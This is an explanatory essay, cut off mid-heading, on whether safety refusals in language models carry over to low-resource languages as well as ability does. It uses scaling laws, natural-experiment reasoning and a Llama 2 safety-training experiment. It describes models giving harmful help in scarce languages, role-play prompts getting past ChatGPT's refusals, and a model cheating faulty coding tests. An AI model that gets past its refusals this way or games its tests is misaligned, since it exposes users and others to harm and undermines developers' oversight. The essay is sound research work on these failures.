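# Languages as a natural experiment in how alignment generalizes with data abundance

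## What is being compared, and why languages might allow it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text in many languages, but far more of it is in English than in any other. Khmer and Swahili each make up less than a tenth of one percent of the web pages that developers typically use. Developers then train the models, again mostly in English, to be helpful and to decline dangerous requests. People write to the finished models in all of these languages. Whether a model behaves as well in the languages it has rarely seen is a question about generalization, which is how a model behaves in situations its training did not cover. The answer matters beyond languages to alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as people intend, because it is impractical to supervise a model on every task it will meet.

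The question goes back to InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of the training data was English. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story prompts of the same sort, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper, said of the result a year later, "But we don't know why," in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Leike added that refusals often generalize very differently. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse help with crimes, but users could still talk it into helping by asking it to play a role. Leike could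 not say why one behavior spread and the other did not, and doubted that anyone could.

This evidence is thin. Ouyang and colleagues picked prompts that illustrated the behavior, did not count how often InstructGPT succeeded in other languages, and noticed that it often replied in English. Their example was in French and Leike's was in German. Both languages have plenty of text on the web, so neither example is evidence about Khmer. Leike's example of a refusal that failed to generalize involved trick prompts, with no change of language. A common reply to Leike is that the training acts on concepts that languages share inside the model. If so, one might expect refusal to transfer across languages as well as instruction following does, but Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, found that English-only refusal training was not enough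 to make it transfer.

### How a model learns to answer and to refuse

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this over an enormous collection of text gives the model nearly everything it can do in any language, but it does not make the model helpful or careful. A model that has only learned to continue web pages may well answer a question with another question, as GPT-3 did with the frog.

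Later training changes that. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they trained InstructGPT by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Each step used between 13,000 and 33,000 prompts. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that all this took less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining, and describes it as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had. If later training mostly unlocks existing abilities, then what it can unlock in Khmer depends on what the model learned to do in Khmer during pretraining.

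Safety training is later training, using examples or human preferences, meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave well. InstructGPT had little safety training. Its contractors prioritized helpfulness during training, and OpenAI listed reliable refusal as an open research problem. Refusal has since become the standard measure of safety in multilingual studies, because researchers can translate a fixed set of requests and count how many the model declines.

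The refusal rate on harmful requests can mislead on its own, because a model that declines everything scores perfectly and is useless. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) therefore measures harmful refusal, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, separately from harmless refusal, the share of harmless requests that it declines. Selectivity is the first rate minus the second. A model that declines 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones has a selectivity of 85 percentage points, while a model that declines everything has a selectivity of zero. Measuring the two rates separately also helps distinguish a loss of safety from a general loss of the ability to follow instructions.

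### Natural experiments with a dose

In a drug trial, researchers decide who receives how much. Where they cannot, circumstances sometimes do it for them, and a comparison that uses such an accident is a natural experiment. *Natural Experiments*, a review of the method in public health, traces it to John Snow's study of cholera in nineteenth-century London. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, define it broadly: events outside a researcher's control divide a population into exposed and unexposed groups, "or groups with differing degrees of exposure". Other authors insist that the assignment be as good as random. Craig and colleagues regard that as one end of a spectrum. (Languages sit a long way from that end. Nobody handed out web text by lottery.)

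British sugar rationing exposed children to different degrees. It ended in September 1953, so a child's date of birth determined how many of its first 1,000 days after conception were under rationing. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception*, studied 63,433 people born around that date. People with longer early exposure to rationing had a lower risk of heart disease and stroke in adulthood, and those exposed in the womb and for one to two years after birth had a rate about 20% below that of people who were never exposed. This pattern, in which the response changes in step with exposure, is called a dose-response relationship. It is stronger evidence than a difference between two groups, because an accidental difference would have to line up with every step of exposure to produce it.

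Languages can take the place of the birth cohorts. A single model answers in English, Thai and Yoruba with the same weights and architecture (the layout of its computations), and it went through one safety training procedure. Its amount of pretraining text, which is the dose, varies between languages by orders of magnitude. The responses are what the model can do in each language and how reliably it refuses there. Comparisons between models lack this advantage because models trained on different amounts of text usually also differ in size, developer and safety training.

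Researchers who study generalization usually have to create the variation they want to study. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) constructed 69 shifts between training and test conditions, across eight categories, to see how reward models behave outside their training data. They found that the reward models did not learn by default to judge instruction following, and favored personas that resembled internet text. The shifts differ in kind and no single quantity orders all 69, whereas languages can be roughly ordered by how much text each has.

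### Reading two curves

Many dose-response curves start at a floor, climb, and level off as the dose increases. Pharmacologists summarize such a curve by its half-maximal dose, the dose at which the response is halfway between its floor and its top. For languages, the dose is the amount of text in the language, and the response's level in English can serve as the top.

In a hypothetical model, ability has a half-maximal dose of 1 billion tokens and refusal of harmful requests has one of 10 billion. If both follow the simplest saturating curve, each response at dose D has moved a fraction D / (D + H) of the way from its starting level to its maximum, where H is its half-maximal dose. English, with trillions of tokens, is then practically at the top of both curves.

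| Text in the language (tokens) | Ability, as % of the way from floor to English | Refusal, on the same scale | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 billion | 50 | 9 | 41 |
| 3 billion | 75 | 23 | 52 |
| 10 billion | 91 | 50 | 41 |
| 100 billion | 99 | 91 | 8 |

The dangerous languages in this model are those with a moderate amount of text. With 3 billion tokens in a language, the model can do most of what it does in English, including harmful tasks, but it refuses less than a quarter as often. With 0.1 billion, it hardly refuses, but it can hardly help either. Adding text to a very scarce language would at first widen the gap between ability and refusal, since going from 0.1 to 3 billion tokens raises ability by 66 points and refusal by only 22. A result like this would mean that safety needs about ten times as much text as ability does, so competence in a language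 would be a poor guide to safe behavior in it.

Identical curves would mean something quite different. The model would refuse less in Khmer to just the extent that it did everything less well in Khmer, and there would be no special weakness of safety to explain. More text, or whatever else improved the language, would be expected to repair both. (The order could also be reversed, with refusal holding up in languages where the model can barely form a sentence.)

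The table also shows why comparing English with only one other language gives little evidence. The gap is 8 points at both 0.1 billion and 100 billion tokens, so a researcher who tested only those two languages would conclude that ability and refusal go together. Real curves may not have this shape or be equally steep, which is another reason to test many languages across the range.

### What a causal reading requires

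A researcher can attribute such a gap to the amount of text only if they know how much text the model was trained on in each language, nothing else that affects the outcome varies with that amount, and ability and safety are measured on comparable scales.

The first two conditions are hard to meet even for sugar. Zhu and Zhang used the end of rationing to study cancer. In *Reassessing the causal interpretation of the UK sugar-rationing natural experiment*, Cirillo (2026) objected that household sugar intake had already risen from 41 to about 63 grams a day before the September cutoff, compared with about 72 afterwards, and that people also began to eat 12.6% more fat. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Reply to Cirillo*, answered that they had estimated the effect of growing up under the rationing regime, "not of a measured sugar dose", and conceded that sugar and calories cannot be fully separated.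 The gradient still held in a trend test they added, in which each further six months under rationing went with a cancer rate between 8% and 26% lower, depending on the cancer.

For language models, the web crawl plays the role of the ration book. Most developers do not publish how much text in each language they used for pretraining, so researchers instead use a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Aziz and colleagues divide languages by this share as follows.

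| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages in their study |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
| Medium-resource | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian |
| Low-resource | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |

A language's share of the web crawl only roughly approximates its share of a given model's training data, because developers filter the crawl, add books and code, and may deliberately increase the weight of scarce languages. The tiers are also wide. If a model trained on 10 trillion tokens in exactly these proportions, the 0.1% line would fall at 10 billion tokens. The entire range where ability most exceeds refusal in the invented example would then fall within the low-resource tier, and averaging over that tier would obscure it.

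Researchers also disagree about how to label languages by resource level. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) counts Chinese among its non-high-resource languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) disputes an earlier study's grouping of Polish, Thai and Yoruba as mid- and low-resourced, and argues that only Yoruba clearly qualifies as low. It treats resource status as having several dimensions, and lists each language's number of speakers, its UNESCO status and a class from 0 to 5 for the language technology available. These measures describe a language's situation better, but they are a worse measure of how much of the language a model saw in training, because speakers and software are not training text.

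A confounder is a factor that varies with the dose and also affects the response, and comparisons between languages have many. One is safety training. The whole model goes through the same procedure, but the training data contains far more English than Yoruba, so a scarce language usually has a low dose of both kinds of training. Other confounders include script, how closely the language is related to English, and the test itself. *Who Transfers Safety?* uses strict translations of the same requests because requests collected from native speakers would also differ in meaning, context and length. This removes one confounder but may add another, because translations into scarce languages are often worse.

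Putting ability and refusal on comparable scales may be the hardest of the three requirements. Guessing on a four-option multiple-choice exam scores 25% on average, while the refusal rate could fall to zero. Scaling each measure from its own floor to its English level corrects for this, but not for the exam's difficulty. The harder the exam, the more data in a language the model needs to get halfway from the floor to its English score, so a researcher could create or remove the gap between ability and refusal by choosing the exam. The fairest measure of ability is probably how well the model handles harmless requests of the same form and difficulty as the harmful ones.

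A model can appear safer in a language simply because it is less competent in it. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of a request 99.2% of the time in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of the time in four lower-resource languages. Their rate of harmful answers also fell, from 64.3% to 52.7%. But when the researchers examined 200 non-harmful answers from these models in Chinese and Hindi, they classed only 40.0% as genuine refusals, and 51.5% as language-related evasions or failures to produce a usable answer. The researchers tested understanding and judged answers on different outputs, so the link between the two is an association. Even so, the results show that the share of non-harmful answers cannot serve as the safety curve.

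### How close existing studies come

No one seems to have attempted the explicit test so far, which would estimate one half-maximal dose for ability and another for refusal in the same model and compare them. Ouyang and colleagues came close when they called for research on how well the generalization of instruction following scales with capability. Most later studies set out to measure, explain or close a safety gap, and chose their languages for that purpose.

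*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) covers English and four African languages (Twi, Amharic, Hausa and Swahili), but none with a middling amount of data. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) covers six languages and, as a control, compares models with and without safety training in each, to measure how much the training improves safety and reduces usefulness. A model without safety training could provide the floor for a refusal curve. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues reviewed 207 studies and reported that harmful output rises from 1% in English to 35% in languages like Hausa, Igbo and Javanese, while instruction following drops by 20 percentage points. The two measures have different floors and ceilings, so these figures can't show whether refusal or instruction following weakens first.

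Aziz and colleagues cover the widest range of languages among these studies, with 23, but they set out to learn why refusal fails and summarize their refusal rates mainly by tier. To plot two curves from such data, a researcher would need a token count for each language and a matched ability score for each refusal rate.

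## How ability in a language depends on the amount of training text

People who disagree about why safety varies between languages generally agree that a model is usually less capable in a language when it was trained on less text in that language. Ability is also easier to study than safety, because developers have long wanted to predict how much a model will improve with more text. They do this with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts new text, and it is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that actually came next.

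The standard form, from Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers choose the other constants to fit the results of many training runs.

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), the largest multilingual study of its kind at the time, fitted such laws to 774 training runs. Its models had 10 million to 8 billion parameters and trained on anywhere from one language to more than 400. The text came from MADLAD-400, a filtered collection of Common Crawl pages. To compare languages fairly, the study measured loss in 48 of them in a way that does not depend on how the tokenizer splits words.

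For English, the fitted law predicts that a model with 2 billion parameters will have a loss of 1.53 after 1 billion tokens, 1.05 after 10 billion, 0.86 after 100 billion and 0.79 after 1 trillion. Each further tenfold increase in text lowers the loss by about 40% as much as the previous one. Languages with little training text are on the steep part of this curve, where extra text lowers the loss most.

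Longpre and colleagues also trained models on one language at a time, and plotted the results for English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. The six curves were nearly parallel, so a given increase in training produced a similar improvement in each language, but the Hindi and Swahili curves bent upward in the longer runs. MADLAD-400 has 2.8 trillion tokens of English but only 7.9 billion of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili, so those runs had to repeat the same text and gained less from each repetition.

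The parallel curves support the natural experiment, because languages with different amounts of text can be points on a single dose-response curve only if they respond to text in similar ways. The fitted exponents look less alike, ranging from 0.26 for Swahili to 0.64 for French, but they are unstable. Switching from a vocabulary of English tokens to one built for many languages raised the English exponent from 0.41 to 0.63, while the same kind of switch lowered the French one from 0.64 to 0.45. The Swahili law also has an E of zero, which would make Swahili text perfectly predictable. The curves are probably a better guide than the exponents, though only over the range of model sizes and amounts of text tested.

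### Effective data

Chatbots train on many languages at once, and what a model learns from one language can help it in another. To allow for this, Longpre and colleagues replaced D in the scaling law with a quantity they call effective data:

effective data = S(text in the language) + τ₁ × S(text in language 1) + τ₂ × S(text in language 2) + τ₃ × S(text in language 3) + τ₀ × S(all other text)

Each τ is a weight, the value of a token in some other language as a fraction of a token in the language itself. Three other languages have weights of their own, and the rest share one. (The researchers picked the three that appeared most often alongside the target language in their training mixtures, which worked better than picking the ones they expected to help most.)

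The function S discounts repetition. Until the model has gone through all the unique text in a language once, S is simply the number of tokens. After that,

S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

where U is the number of unique tokens, D is the number the model has trained on, counting repeats, and λ sets how fast repetition loses its value. If λ were 0.5, two passes through the text would be worth 1.8 times as much as one, four passes 2.6 times as much, and no number of passes would be worth more than three times as much.

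Repetition on this scale is common for scarce languages. One of the study's mixtures, Unimax, balances languages more evenly than the web does, with 5% of its tokens in English and 0.72% in Swahili. A run of 1 trillion tokens therefore includes 50 billion tokens of English, a small part of what was available, and 7.2 billion of Swahili, which takes more than nine passes through all the available Swahili text. The run uses about seven times as much English as Swahili, although the collection contains about 3,600 times as much.

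The next table shows effective data for two hypothetical scarce languages in a model that also trains on 1 trillion tokens of English and 100 billion of a third language. The weights are invented, and λ is 0.5. Language A is closely related to the third language, but language B is not. All amounts in the table are in billions of tokens.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Unique text in the language | 0.5 | 5 |
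| Passes through it | 4 | 1 |
| Effective data from the language itself | 1.3 | 5 |
| From the third language (weight 0.1 for A, 0.01 for B) | 10 | 1 |
| From English (weight 0.005 for A, 0.002 for B) | 5 | 2 |
| Total effective data | 16.3 | 8 |

Language A has a tenth as much text as language B but twice as much effective data, more than 90% of which comes from text in other languages. English has 2,000 times as much unique text as language A, but only about 60 times as much effective data.

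### How much other languages contribute

Longpre and colleagues tested whether the extra terms improve the formula's predictions. They fitted it to runs with one language, with two, and with the Unimax mixture, then predicted the loss for held-out mixtures of 4 to 50 languages. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The formula scored 0.64 when it used only the amount of text in the target language, and 0.66 when it also included all other text under one shared weight. Giving three languages separate weights raised the score to 0.82. So the loss in a language depends on which other languages the model trains on, as well as how much other text there is.

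The shared weight improved the predictions more when the researchers held out the largest models instead. R² was −0.75 with only the target language's own text, far worse than guessing the average, and 0.89 with the other text included. But these scores are averages over eight languages, and only Swahili has really scarce training text.

Training on other languages can give a model a large head start. Longpre and colleagues took models trained on Unimax's 420 languages, continued their training in a single language, and compared them with models trained on that language from scratch. Counting only the single-language stage, the models trained from scratch needed 144 to 283 billion tokens to catch up, depending on the language. MADLAD-400 has far less unique text than that in Hindi or Swahili. Some of the head start came from text in the same language, which typically made up 1.4% of the earlier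 training.

Training text in one language can improve a model's ability in a language from another family, contrary to the assumption in an earlier scaling law by Yifei He and colleagues. *ShapleyLaw* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained on 50% Chinese, 49.5% Spanish and 0.5% Japanese with one trained with the Spanish and Japanese shares swapped. The model with more Japanese was much better at Chinese, which shares many words with Japanese but belongs to a different family from both Japanese and Spanish. The paper's own scaling law gives every pair of languages a weight, based on how much adding one language lowers the loss in the other, averaged over the possible sets of other training languages. The pattern of weights hardly changed between models with 50 million and 243 million parameters. This suggests that the weights can be estimated with little compute, although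 both models are tiny by current standards.

The weights change with scale, though. *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found, in more than 300 training runs of 5 to 100 billion tokens, that languages helped each other less as the total amount of text grew. Longpre and colleagues saw the same tendency, and also found that larger models transfer more between languages. Frontier models are much larger and trained on far more text, which have opposing effects on transfer, so it is hard to say how much today's models gain from it.

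Guo and colleagues define a language's effective share as the amount of single-language training that would produce the same loss, divided by all the tokens in the multilingual run. They model it as

effective share = own share + help × (1 − e^(−η × own share))

where "help" is the weighted sum of the other languages' shares and η sets how quickly a language reaches the full benefit. With invented values of 0.2 for the help and 50 for η, a language with 0.1% of the training text would have an effective share of about 1.1%, eleven times its actual one. A language with 10% would have about 30%, only three times its actual share.

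This formula and the one in *ATLAS* give different results for the scarcest languages. If a language has no text at all, Guo and colleagues' formula gives it an effective share of zero, while the *ATLAS* formula would still give language A in the example 15 billion effective tokens. Zero seems more plausible, because a model has to see some Khmer before it can connect Khmer words with anything it learned elsewhere. Just above zero, each token would then both teach the language itself and let the model draw more on what it learned from other languages. If that is right, ability should climb very steeply over the first small amounts of text, a range where few studies have more than a language or two.

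### The cost of adding languages

Other languages can also get in the way. A model has a limited number of parameters, and when developers add languages without enlarging it, its loss in each language tends to rise. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues measured it by training models of 11 sizes on mixtures of up to 50 languages, in equal amounts, and fitting

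L = E + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

where K is the number of languages and D is now the amount of text per language. They estimated φ at 0.11 and ψ at −0.04. Doubling the number of languages therefore raises the term for model size by about 8%, because more languages compete for the same parameters, and lowers the term for text by about 3%, because the languages help each other.

A developer who wants to serve four times as many languages without losing quality in any of them would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language would need 32% less text than before, because some of what the model learns from one language transfers to others. The amount of computation would still rise 3.8-fold, almost in proportion to the number of languages. These figures assume that every language has the same amount of text and that none of it repeats, so they fit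 a group of well-supplied languages better than a language with little text, such as Yoruba.

Training on a second language often hurt more than it helped. The researchers trained models with 2 billion parameters on equal parts of two languages and counted how many tokens they needed to match a model trained on one of the languages alone. They measured only some of the pairs directly and estimated the rest. On average, a model trained on two languages needed more text in the target language than the single-language model did, even when the two languages shared a script. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. Training on related languages therefore does not reliably make up for a shortage of text in the target language, and for some pairs the weights in the worked example should be negative.

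Interference harmed larger models less. This complicates comparisons between models, because the same Swahili text probably has less effect on a small model than on a large one.

### Scores of current models

The laws predict loss, but users care about whether the answers are right. The most common test of that across languages is Global-MMLU, which translates MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, into 42 languages. The questions are the same in every language, so researchers can compare the scores directly. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each recent Claude model's score in each language as a percentage of its English score. Of the four models, Fable 5.2 is the most capable and Haiku 5.5 the least.

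| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

Fable 5.2, the strongest model, does almost as well on this exam in Yoruba, a low-resource language, as in English. The gap has narrowed quickly. In an earlier version of Anthropic's table, which used a different human translation of the exam, one older Claude model's Yoruba score was 52.7% of its English score. In 2025 the open model Qwen2.5-72B scored 70.3% in English and 40.1% in Swahili on MMLU-ProX, a harder exam of the same type.

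The gap remains in weaker models and widens across languages in the expected order, with Yoruba scoring lowest for every model. The percentages slightly understate the gap because they include the 25% a model would get by guessing. If Haiku 5.5 scored 90% in English (an invented figure), it would score 78.3% in Yoruba. That is 87% of its English score, but 82% of the way from guessing to its English level.

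Developers often publish only averages. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0% on the Global-MMLU exam over all 42 languages, including Igbo and Chichewa. *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, ranks Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on a shorter version of the exam, with an average of 93.2% over 16 languages. Such averages could hide a serious failure in one language. If 41 languages averaged 95% and the last scored 53%, the overall average would still be 94.0%.

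Translated exams also cover only the topics chosen for the English originals. INCLUDE avoids this limit by taking its questions from regional exams in 44 languages. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 scores 90.5% on INCLUDE and 93.2% on Global-MMLU. The questions differ, so the lower score need not mean that the model is worse at local knowledge, but a score as high as 90.5% makes it unlikely that good multilingual results are just an effect of translated questions.

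All of these exams test reading more than writing. A model can get full marks in Yoruba without writing a single Yoruba sentence. The Claude models in the table could also reason at length before choosing an answer, possibly in English. A model with a near-perfect score may therefore still give clumsy or confused replies to open requests, the kind of task that refusal studies use.

Most languages are not in these exams. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fewer than 100 of the world's 7,000 languages have enough text online to influence a model's training much. For two languages with little text, Chichewa and Māori, the researchers continued training existing models on cleaned-up web pages and machine translations from English. The resulting models did about 12% better than strong multilingual models across 12 tests, and the versions with 4 billion parameters beat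 a general model with 27 billion. For Inuktitut, which has even less text, accuracy was about 14% higher when questions were first machine-translated into English than when the model received them directly. This suggests that the model already had some of the ability in English but could not use it when questioned in Inuktitut.

### Why token counts misstate the dose

A language's share of the web, or even its exact token count in the training data, is a poor measure of the dose that matters for ability. It leaves out how often the developer repeated the text, how much the model learned from other languages, and how large the model is. Zamir and colleagues sort languages into tiers by word count, but they call the boundaries indicative and note that reaching English-level performance also depends on the writing system and on transfer. Two languages in the same tier can have very different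 effective doses, and the language with less text can even have the larger one, as the worked example shows.

Raw token counts are most misleading for scarce languages, where the natural experiment most needs precision. Text in other languages can make up most of the effective training data for a scarce language, while it adds little to the enormous supply of English. The number of Swahili tokens at which ability reaches half its maximum would therefore depend as much on the other languages in the training data as on Swahili itself.

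Researchers could avoid this problem by leaving out token counts and plotting refusal against ability for each language. A mistake about the amount of training text in a language would then do no harm, because it would shift both measurements together, and researchers could still see whether refusal is lower than ability would predict. The exam would have to be hard enough, or the model weak enough, for scores to vary between languages. On Global-MMLU, Fable 5.2's scores in all 14 other languages are within 1.5% of its English score, which leaves almost no variation to plot.

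This plot alone could not explain any gap it showed. The weights in these scaling laws describe how much text in one language helps a model predict text in another, and nobody has shown that the same weights apply to refusal. A billion tokens of English might help a model a lot in understanding a request in Khmer but very little in declining it, or the reverse. The same training text would then amount to different effective doses for ability and refusal in Khmer.

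## First view: ability reaches further than safety

In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that an AI system's capabilities generalize better than its alignment. Applied to languages, this means that a model's abilities should transfer from English to Khmer better than its refusals do. Some amount of Khmer text would then be enough for competent answers but too little for safe ones.

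Soares had much more capable systems in mind. He argues that at some point an AI will generalize well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering with little specific training, but its good behavior will not generalize as far. He calls this the "sharp left turn". His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on more of their genes, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which helped them do so. Their descendants became clever enough to understand genetics and build rockets, but they did not start having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. Human intelligence extended to tasks that no ancestor had faced, while human desires stopped matching what selection had rewarded.

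Soares's explanation is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to reason and plan, so training pushes a system toward general competence from many directions. It pushes far less toward any particular use of that competence. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, also from 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that "reality hits back" when a system has a wrong belief, because its predictions fail and training corrects it. A goal that matches the developers' goal in every training case but differs elsewhere causes no failed prediction, so training doesn't correct it.

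Supporters also point out that general ability lowers the loss on almost any training task, even a badly designed one. If a coding exercise has faulty tests, a model that learns to cheat by getting around them may still become a better programmer. A system can also correct flaws in its abilities after training. If it keeps misreading maps, it has a reason to fix the habit whatever its aims are, but it has no such reason to fix an aim that its developers dislike.

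Soares grants that human developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee the problem and adjust the training. This matters for languages because a developer who finds that a model rarely refuses harmful requests in Khmer can add safety examples in Khmer.

### The predicted band

Soares's argument about feedback extends fairly easily to languages, though Soares did not discuss them. Every Khmer sentence in the pretraining text corrects some of the model's mistakes about Khmer. Hardly any of them correct a failure to refuse, since few web pages show someone declining a dangerous request. The safety examples do correct that failure, but most are in English, so refusing in Khmer depends on the model connecting a Khmer request with what it learned from English ones.

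The prediction also assumes that refusing requires a closer connection between the languages than answering does. This is plausible because a chatbot usually answers requests, and refusal is an exception it learned from comparatively few examples. If the chatbot only partly recognizes a request as one of the exceptions, it will probably answer.

In languages with moderately scarce data, as in the first section's invented example, a model would then understand enough to help with a harmful request but would not refuse it. In languages with even less data, it would understand too little to help much.

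The half-maximal doses from that example give a rough idea of the band's size. Suppose that a model can carry out every request in English and refuses every harmful one. In other languages it can carry out only a share of requests, and it refuses only a share of the harmful ones it could carry out. If being able to carry out a request makes refusal neither more nor less likely, the share of harmful requests that get competent help is

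ability × (1 − refusal)

The table gives this share, in percent, for three pairs of half-maximal doses.

| Text in the language (tokens) | Ability 1 billion, refusal 10 billion | Both 1 billion | Ability 10 billion, refusal 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 45 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 billion | 58 | 19 | 6 |
| 10 billion | 45 | 8 | 5 |
| 100 billion | 9 | 1 | 1 |

Some harmful help appears in the middle of every column, even where ability and refusal have the same curve. A model that can carry out half of all requests, and refuses half of the harmful ones among them, helps with a quarter. So a researcher who finds languages with competent, harmful answers has not yet confirmed the first view. Identical curves of any shape can produce at most 25%, though, so a much higher share would be good evidence that refusal needs more text than ability does. (The limit depends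 on the assumption of independence. A model that refused exactly the harmful requests it understood would give no harmful help in any language.)

### An early experiment with Llama 2

In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, refused harmful requests far less often in low-resource languages, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to find out where in training such a gap arises. The models they used are now outdated, but their experiment remains the founding one for this view.

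The researchers put the same harmful requests to a model in many languages, translated the answers back into English, and had GPT-4 sort them into harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant replies. They computed two rates:

harmful rate = harmful answers / (harmful answers + refusals)

following rate = 1 − irrelevant replies / all replies

The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant replies, so a model cannot score well on it by talking nonsense. The instruction-following rate counts a refusal as a success, since a model has to understand a harmful request to refuse it.

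They then tested Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, before it had any safety training. Its harmful rate averaged 77.4% in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and 80.4% in five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). The gap was only 3 percentage points because the model was hardly safe in either group.

Next, they translated an English collection of safety examples into the other languages and trained the model on all the languages together. One version of the model was only trained to imitate good answers, while another then went through preference training, in which a reward model scored its answers. They also tested Meta's chat version of Llama 2, but Meta had not disclosed which languages its safety data included.

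| Training | Harmful rate, high-resource (%) | Reduction (points) | Harmful rate, low-resource (%) | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | | 80.4 | |
| Imitation | 57.4 | 20.0 | 70.6 | 9.8 |
| Imitation, then preferences | 66.0 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 2.4 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 41.8 | 57.0 | 23.4 |

The table gives reductions recalculated from the harmful rates, because the published reductions contain errors. The paper reports 23.0, 14.4 and 44.8 points for the high-resource languages. Each is exactly 3 points too high, apparently because the researchers subtracted from the low-resource starting rate of 80.4% instead of the high-resource one. The paper's text also gives the low-resource reductions as "less than 7%" for imitation and zero for preference training, although its figures imply 9.8 and 2.4 points. After these corrections, the low-resource languages still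 gained much less from safety training, but in Meta's version they gained more than half as much as the high-resource languages.

Preference training, applied to the model that had already learned by imitation, raised the harmful rate by 8.6 points in the high-resource languages and 7.4 in the low-resource ones. The reward model used in this training was poor. Given two answers, it picked the better one 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, compared with 50% for random guessing.

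### Why the researchers blamed pretraining

Shen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck probably lies in pretraining, even though the gap in harmful rates appears only after it. They had balanced the safety examples across languages, so a shortage of examples in Hausa or Igbo could not explain the gap. Training on Kamba examples alone left the harmful rate in Kamba almost unchanged, at 75% compared with 74% before, while training on English examples alone cut the English rate from 86% to 43%. They suggested that the model had seen too little text in low-resource languages during pretraining to learn from safety examples in those languages, and that the reward model failed for the same reason.

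Lucas and colleagues adopted this explanation in their review and cited an accuracy of 49–50% for reward models in low-resource languages. Those figures match the scores of two versions of a single reward model from Shen and colleagues (49.4% and 49.9%), so they add little independent support.

The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The same small translation program produced all the non-English safety examples, and it probably translated less well into Kamba than into Spanish, so the examples may have differed in quality even though their number was balanced across languages. A model would learn little from garbled Kamba text, however much Kamba it had read before.

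The researchers' most direct test of pretraining also gave a weak result. They repeated the imitation training on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text, including text in low-resource languages. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than before in both low-resource and high-resource languages. The extra text may have made the model a little safer, but it did not narrow the gap between the two groups.

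In this small model, the English examples helped mostly in English. They cut the harmful rate only from 79% to 73% in Spanish, and in French it rose from 70% to 76%. Scarcity cannot explain these poor results, because both languages have plenty of text.

### Did ability hold up better?

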